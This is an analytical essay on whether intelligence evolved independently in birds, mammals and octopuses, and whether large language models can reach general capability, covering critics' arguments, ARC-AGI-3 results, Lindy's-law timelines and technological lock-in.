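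The mammalian neocortex, which handles much of reasoning and perception, has six layers of neurons. In birds, a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) does similar work with clusters of neurons instead of layers. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that the circuits in the two regions were alike and concluded that mammals and birds had both inherited them. Luis Puelles later found that the regions grow from different parts of the embryo and concluded that they had evolved separately.

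Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 reopened the question with newer methods. University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025) describes two of them. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues followed developing neurons in chickens, mice and geckos, recording when and where each type formed and which genes it used. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues recorded which genes were active in individual cells across much of the chicken forebrain and compared them with those of mice and lizards.

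The mature circuits were similar, but they formed at different times, in a different order and in different parts of the brain. Most excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, use different sets of genes in birds and mammals. The exceptions include some neurons that resemble those in the mammalian hippocampus. Researchers were surprised to find that bird neurons that start out in different regions can mature into the same type. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen signals, have changed much less, and birds still have most of the types found in other vertebrates.

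In the third study, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues used deep learning to compare the DNA that controls genes in these cells. Mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of this DNA that influence how the neocortex or the DVR develops. So birds and mammals seem to have evolved their circuits separately, but partly from inherited components.

### Two routes or one solution

These results could mean that there are two routes to intelligence, or that evolution found one solution twice. Experts disagreed about whether the papers supported Karten or Puelles, and García-Moreno said both had been right. The results count against the claim that every route passes through the same steps, because development and most excitatory cells differ. But the finished circuits are alike, so the results are consistent with the claim that only designs near one good design work. Maria Tosches,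 who studies how vertebrate brains develop, thinks that vertebrates have only a few ways to build an intelligent brain.

The similarity may also be limited to certain circuits. The study by Rueda-Alaña and colleagues examined sensory circuits, and two brains could process sights and sounds in the same way but reason differently. None of the three studies tested what the animals could do.

Octopuses are a better test of whether a different design can work. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates was probably a small, worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. According to Quanta Magazine, octopus brains look nothing like ours apart from being made of neurons, yet octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jars, escape from tanks and carry shells as shields. If these feats require the same kind of intelligence as a crow's, then the vertebrate circuit isn't necessary for that intelligence.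 But these are a few striking behaviours, not scores on a common test, and an animal can unscrew a jar by trial and error without understanding how the lid works.

### Why the evidence stops short of general capability

Birds, mammals and octopuses all inherited neurons from a distant common ancestor, so none of them shows that intelligence can arise without neurons. That ancestor may also have had simple ways of learning that all three groups have kept. This shared inheritance makes them less independent examples of evolved intelligence.

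A more serious limitation is that crows and octopuses fall far short of general capability as defined here. Some animals learn skills from one another, but only humans are known to have built up knowledge over generations until they had science, so evolution provides only one known example of success at that level.

The other lineages may have fallen short for reasons unrelated to the design of their brains. Most octopuses live only a year or two, and mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch, so even a brilliant octopus would have little chance to teach the next generation. A capable brain is evidently not enough by itself, since humans had brains much like ours for well over 100,000 years before anyone invented writing. An AI system that learns from human text starts with much of the accumulated knowledge those people lacked.

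Human intelligence is even weaker evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because we could only find ourselves where it had evolved. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that this problem affects evidence from other intelligent animals less, because we could have existed without clever crows or octopuses.

Suppose a planet has nine other lineages that could become as clever as a crow. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, observers would find at least two clever lineages about 0.3% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, the figure is about 80%. Finding clever birds and octopuses therefore favours the view that this level of intelligence isn't extremely hard to reach from an animal with neurons. It doesn't show how hard it was to get from single cells to an animal with neurons, because every observer descended from such an animal would find that those steps had succeeded.

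## The dispute over large language models

Many researchers expect large language models (LLMs) to reach general capability with further development, and several well-known ones expect them to stop short of it. The second group often calls LLMs a local maximum. Taken literally, that is false, because a design at a local maximum has no better neighbour and LLMs are still improving. A more careful version places them in the basin of a maximum that is too low:

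*Starting from today's language models, every sequence of changes that developers would accept ends below general capability.*

Such models could be very useful and could improve for years, just as Dreyfus's climber makes progress until reaching the top of the tree. The claim also differs from the complaint that LLMs need far more language than a child does, since an inefficient design can still reach general capability. To test the claim, we need to know which ability LLMs are supposed to be unable to gain, and which changes developers would accept.

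### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to producing text one token at a time. In talks from 2023 LeCun argued that errors build up. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in a thousand, the chance of no error is 37% over a thousand tokens and about 0.005% over ten thousand. LeCun would rather train networks to predict how the world changes, using an abstract representation instead of words or pixels, and use those predictions to plan. His company, AMI Labs, says current AI generates content well but struggles with cause and effect and with behaving reliably in physical settings, according to Daily AI Bites' *The $18.8 Billion AI Brain Drain*.

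Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to where LLMs get their knowledge. He argued in a September 2025 interview that LLMs learn to imitate what people say, whereas animals learn from what happens when they act, and keep learning all their lives. A report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) makes a similar point about robots. A system that learns only from text or video typically learns which things go together, while one that acts can test what causes what. The report adds that a body is enough for learning this way but not strictly necessary.

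François Chollet distinguishes the skills a system has stored from its ability to handle a problem it has never seen. In 2019, Chollet introduced a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI to measure that ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports Chollet's 2025 argument that LLMs had grown enormously since 2019, yet GPT-4.5 solved only about 10% of the puzzles, while people solved more than 95%. Chollet also thought, according to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, that some apparent progress came from human annotators patching one weakness after another, and favoured combining deep learning with program synthesis, an automatic search for a short program that fits the examples.

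The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 2001 that neural networks need explicit symbols, such as variables and rules that apply to any object. Marcus expects networks without them to fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training examples. Marcus's best-known warning is the March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

In 2026, some doubters came from inside the large laboratories. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build superintelligence with the methods that succeeded in games. Jerry Tworek had been one of OpenAI's firmest believers that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece for AGI. By August, Tworek had concluded that it had not led to AGI and was working on a new architecture, according to 机器之心's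 *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026).

These people disagree about how far back the field would have to go:

| Proposal | What it keeps | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern | Neural networks, including LLMs | The training recipe |
| Sutton, Silver | Neural networks | Human text as the main source of knowledge |
| LeCun | Deep learning | Predicting and producing text token by token |
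| Chollet, Marcus | Deep learning as one component | Adds program search or explicit symbols |
| Sublime | – | Deep neural networks as the basis of AI |

The first and last rows show how wide the range of views is. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that very large networks, trained in large steps on small and varied data, might land in a basin where they generalise as people do. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely", but if it is right, the missing design is only a change of settings away from an LLM. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues that deep networks of every kind are poor candidates for AGI, which would mean that most of the work of the past fifteen years went into the wrong kind of design.

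In a survey in AAAI's report, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result is often cited as evidence that most experts side with the critics. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the number of participants as 475, of whom 67% worked in academia and 53% in North America. However, participants chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% may describe a smaller group. Only 31% answered the questions on robots, for example, and AAAI warns that those who did were self-selected. The question about scaling was also ambiguous, because someone who expected LLMs to succeed after a few additions could have agreed that scaling alone would not be enough. The survey dates from early 2025, before most of the results that now bear on the dispute.

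### The critics' predictions and the record

LeCun's formula has predicted poorly. Models now often write many thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and the formula implies that they should almost never be right. It wrongly assumes that errors are irrecoverable. If a model notices and repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate falls from one in a thousand tokens to one in a hundred thousand, and a ten-thousand-token output has about a 90% chance of containing no unrepaired errors.

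Mathematical proofs are a severe test of LLMs because one bad step can ruin the whole argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentioned that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about covering every link of a network exactly twice with closed loops. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof, produced by an internal Anthropic model, that refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. In November, a system running another unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of its run. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared the same month. These results challenge the expectation that LLMs would stall at fluent imitation,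 but they are weaker evidence about whether a model can form new concepts, since people had posed the questions.

Chollet's puzzles tell a more complicated story. LLMs had nearly saturated the first two versions by March 2026, largely thanks to software that developers built around the models, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules, work out what counts as winning, and plan. People can solve all of the games. These are scores for LLMs:

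| Model | Date | Setup | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March 2026 | Standard | 0.26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI's settings | 99.9% |

The first figure comes from ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the test, and the second from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Both made LLMs look further from human performance than they may have been, because the score punishes wasted moves heavily. As eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains, it depends on the square of the model's efficiency:

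score = (moves a person needs ÷ moves the model needs)², up to a maximum of 100%

A model that completes a level with ten times as many moves as a person scores 1% for that level, and one that uses twice as many scores 25%. A model can therefore improve a lot while its score stays near zero, and then appear to improve suddenly.

Memory explains another part of the improvement. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while OpenAI's settings also preserve its hidden reasoning and condense long histories. Those settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, Sol completed all six levels with them, whereas no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup. Even so, most of Astra's improvement came from the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a rise from 7.8% to 62.7% with the standard setup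 used for both scores.

Chollet had objected that such surrounding software is human intelligence, which the model only carries out. His objection is fair when the software contains hints for a particular test, but weaker when it provides a general way of remembering, which people also have when they play.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared the model's moves with those of about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's settings, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected efficiency to remain a difference between people and AI. It adds that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, because the games are small, have fixed rules and always have a definite goal.

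So Chollet was right that larger text predictors alone made little progress on the puzzles. But the low scores were also the main evidence that LLMs could not learn unfamiliar tasks, and that evidence no longer holds. In February 2026, Chollet predicted that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year.

Marcus claimed a different kind of vindication, based on how Astra kept its notes. The model used a compact code of its own to record where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make in what order. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls these notes a symbolic model of the world, which Marcus had long said AI needed. Marcus may well be right that AI needs symbols, and the result supports that view. But it also weakens the case that developers must leave LLMs to get them, because Astra wrote the symbols itself. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody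 built a separate symbolic component into the model.

Marcus also expects Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks and to do best where answers can be checked. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do ten hard tasks. In September 2026, Marcus knew of no system that had done any of them.

### Tasks that nobody can mark

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe the same weakness as a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The likely cause is that training by reinforcement learning requires judging each attempt, and a computer can quickly judge a proof or a program but not a research plan or a business strategy.

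If general capability includes open-ended work, a lasting failure at it would keep LLMs below the required level. But the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can grow while LLMs improve at both. If scores on checkable tasks rise from 50 to 90 while scores on open-ended ones rise from 30 to 40, the gap widens from 20 points to 50. The critics would have better support if scores on open-ended work stayed flat while investment kept growing. That would be hard to establish, because a task that is hard to mark during training is also hard to mark in a test. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and argue mainly that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects.

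A different architecture would not obviously help either. A network with LeCun's world model or Sutton's lifelong learning would still need a way to tell whether a business strategy had been good. People have the same difficulty, and manage partly by learning from each other's judgement, much of which they have written down.

### Did developers leave the hill or extend it?

GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained only to predict text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model trained first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning. Astra also writes out reasoning and uses tools. Whether the two designs belong to the same local maximum depends on which designs count as neighbours.

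If neighbouring designs share an architecture and a training objective and differ only in size and data, then developers left the hill when they began to reward models for correct answers, because this changed the objective. Some evidence suggests that the old hill was flattening. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that GPT-4.5 matched GPT-4 after a fifth of its training and gained little from the rest. But if loss follows a power law, much the same pattern would appear without any maximum. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, five times as much compute lowers the avoidable loss by only 15%.

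Now suppose that two designs are neighbours if developers can get from one to the other by continuing to train the same weights, or by connecting the model to something new. Then the additions extended the hill, as the fourth switch did. The network kept what it had learned from text, and each addition made the product more useful, so developers never had to accept a period of worse results. On this definition, a text predictor that seemed stuck in 2024 was not at a local maximum.

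The second definition fits the practical question better, because a laboratory needs to know whether it must give up something that works. It also makes some of the critics' proposals look closer to current systems. In one test that allowed Astra to run code, the model wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver and later a program to predict guards' movements. This is close to the mixture of deep learning and program synthesis that Chollet had recommended. Reinforcement learning also lets a model learn from the results of its own actions, but this is only part of what Sutton wanted, since developers normally stop changing a model's weights when they release it.

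The dispute cannot be settled if each side can define "language model" after seeing the results. A critic could say that any successful system is no longer really a language model, and a supporter could call any future system a language model as long as it produces text. One fixed rule would be to count a system as a language model if most of its knowledge comes from a network trained to predict text. By that rule, Astra is a language model and AlphaZero is not. A system that learned mainly from experience and read the internet later would not be one either, and its success would support Sutton's view.

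### How long a new approach might take

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to the critics in May 2026 without disputing their main claim. He argued that even if LLMs can't become AGI, AGI isn't necessarily far away, because a new approach may be only a few years off.

The estimate uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, by which something that has lasted for a years should be expected to last about a years more. Here the thing that lasts is the wait for the next big advance. If today is equally likely to fall at any point in that wait, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

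t / (a + t)

The Transformer is nine years old, which gives an even chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance (3/12) within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years ago, which gives a 24% chance (5/21) of something comparable within five years. Alexander's figures of three and five years are therefore correct. They also don't depend much on the exact rule. If the chance of an advance were the same every year, with the same even-odds dates, the chances within three and five years would be 21% and 19%.

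The choice of starting point matters far more. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes neural networks themselves, from the 1950s, and written reasoning, from 2024. Applying the formula to those as well gives:

| The missing advance is as big as | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| The Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
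| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Neural networks | About 70 | 23 years | 70 years |

Someone who agrees with Sublime should use the last row, and someone who agrees with Gwern might use the first. They can't use the rule to decide which of them is right. Alexander defends the middle rows by arguing that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning.

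The calculation also estimates the wait for any advance of a certain size, whether or not it would lead to AGI. If only half of such advances would, the 25% falls to about 13%. Alexander expects the growing number of researchers, and eventually help from AI, to shorten the wait. But 43 years separate the multilayer network, in 1967, from deep learning on the same list, which is a reason not to rely on a shorter wait.

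Alexander argues that laboratories do not need a new approach while extra compute still improves LLMs' results. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion as they try existing proposals, after which they continue from where LLMs stopped, with all of the existing computing power. This assumes that the right proposal already exists and would stand out quickly, although small trials can rank designs wrongly. It also assumes that the laboratories would notice the stall. They would if models stopped improving at mathematics, but they might not recognise a stall in open-ended work for years.

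### Lock-in

A new approach can take advantage of today's computers only if it runs well on them. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. The main method for training them was well known in the 1980s, but they became practical at scale only when researchers began using graphics chips made for video games. These chips do many simple calculations at once, which suits the Transformer better than the LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. Chip makers have since designed their products around the Transformer, which will put competing designs at a greater disadvantage.

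The economist Brian Arthur described a more general mechanism in 1989. Many technologies improve as more people adopt them, because users find faults, write tools and train each other. The one that is ahead early can then stay ahead even if another would have become better. Suppose each new AI project chooses between two approaches:

value of A = 10 + 0.1 × number of earlier projects using A

value of B = 4 + 0.3 × number of earlier projects using B

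The first project chooses A because A is worth 10 and B is worth 4. The second also chooses A, which is now worth 10.1, while B is still worth 4. After fifty projects, A is worth 15. If all fifty had chosen B, B would be worth 19, but no project had a reason to be the first to choose it.

Switching to B also gets harder over time. If the field had agreed to use B at the start, its results would have been worse for 30 projects before B overtook A. After 50 projects with A, switching lowers results by 11 points instead of 6, and B needs 55 projects to overtake the level A would have reached with continued use. Making up the early losses takes another 55. Each project that uses A therefore raises the barrier to B in the landscape of research programmes.

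The same example can illustrate Alexander's point about inheritance. If B can use the chips, data and software that developers built for A, it might start at 10 instead of 4. The drop would then be only 5 points, and B would overtake A after 25 projects. An approach that needs a new kind of chip would not get this head start.

Chollet has blamed OpenAI for something like lock-in. In 2024 he said the company had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing the field into LLMs, a remark repeated in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). Radical Ventures, which invests in start-ups, argues that large companies have little incentive to abandon an architecture in which they have invested billions, and that new laboratories can start afresh. The firm has an interest in the claim about new laboratories.

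Lock-in explains how a field could stay with an inferior design, but it doesn't show that the Transformer is inferior, because the best design would attract the same investment and custom chips. The spread of hybrids with fewer attention layers shows that developers have also been willing to replace parts of the Transformer. Not every prominent researcher who moves is leaving for a rival approach. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026.

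### How the rivals perform

Investors are now paying some of the cost of switching to alternatives. TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026) describes their interest in new approaches to architecture. Claw Times reports that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in its first round and LeCun's about $1 billion. Kahn puts the value of Silver's company at $5 billion. This funding makes the alternatives less likely to fail for lack of adequate testing, which was a good reason to discount earlier failures, but the funding isn't evidence that they work.

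In August 2026, Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik unveiled a rival product, a model whose inputs and outputs might be too large for a single computer to handle, according to AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026). It uses neural operators instead of a Transformer. These are networks that learn how a physical quantity such as temperature changes across space and time. 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026) reports their company's claim that the model can take in 5 trillion units of data at once, about 5 million times as many as leading LLMs, but a temperature reading and a word are not comparable units. The model is meant for work such as chip design and weather forecasting, so even complete success there would not show whether its design could lead to general capability.

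The ARC-AGI puzzles allow a more direct comparison. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built AlexNot, a program with no neural network at all. It looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting suggest where to look, and an evolutionary search keeps and varies the candidates that describe the examples most compactly. These are results on the second version of the puzzles:

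| System | Set of puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Public | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| AlexNot combined with a neural system | Competition leaderboard | 31.53% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | Semi-private | 62.22% | $1.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | Semi-private | 72.08% | $2.74 |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so they aren't strictly comparable. Anyone can study the public puzzles while writing a program to solve them. The semi-private ones are unpublished, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that some may have leaked, because testers send them to commercial models. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of more than fifty points.

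If the required level is 10%, at least two designs pass. They share very little, and are more independent than most pairs of AI designs, though people supplied AlexNot's basic ideas by hand. If the level is 60%, only the language model in the table passes. Case and Danger built AlexNot to find out what deep learning lacks. They don't want the field to return to programs without neural networks, and the combined system did better than either of its parts.

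Running Opus 4.8 at high effort on one puzzle costs as much as running AlexNot about 78,000 times. With that much more search, AlexNot's score might keep rising, which would suggest that its design is slow but not yet at its limit, or it might level off because its hand-written ideas can take it no further.
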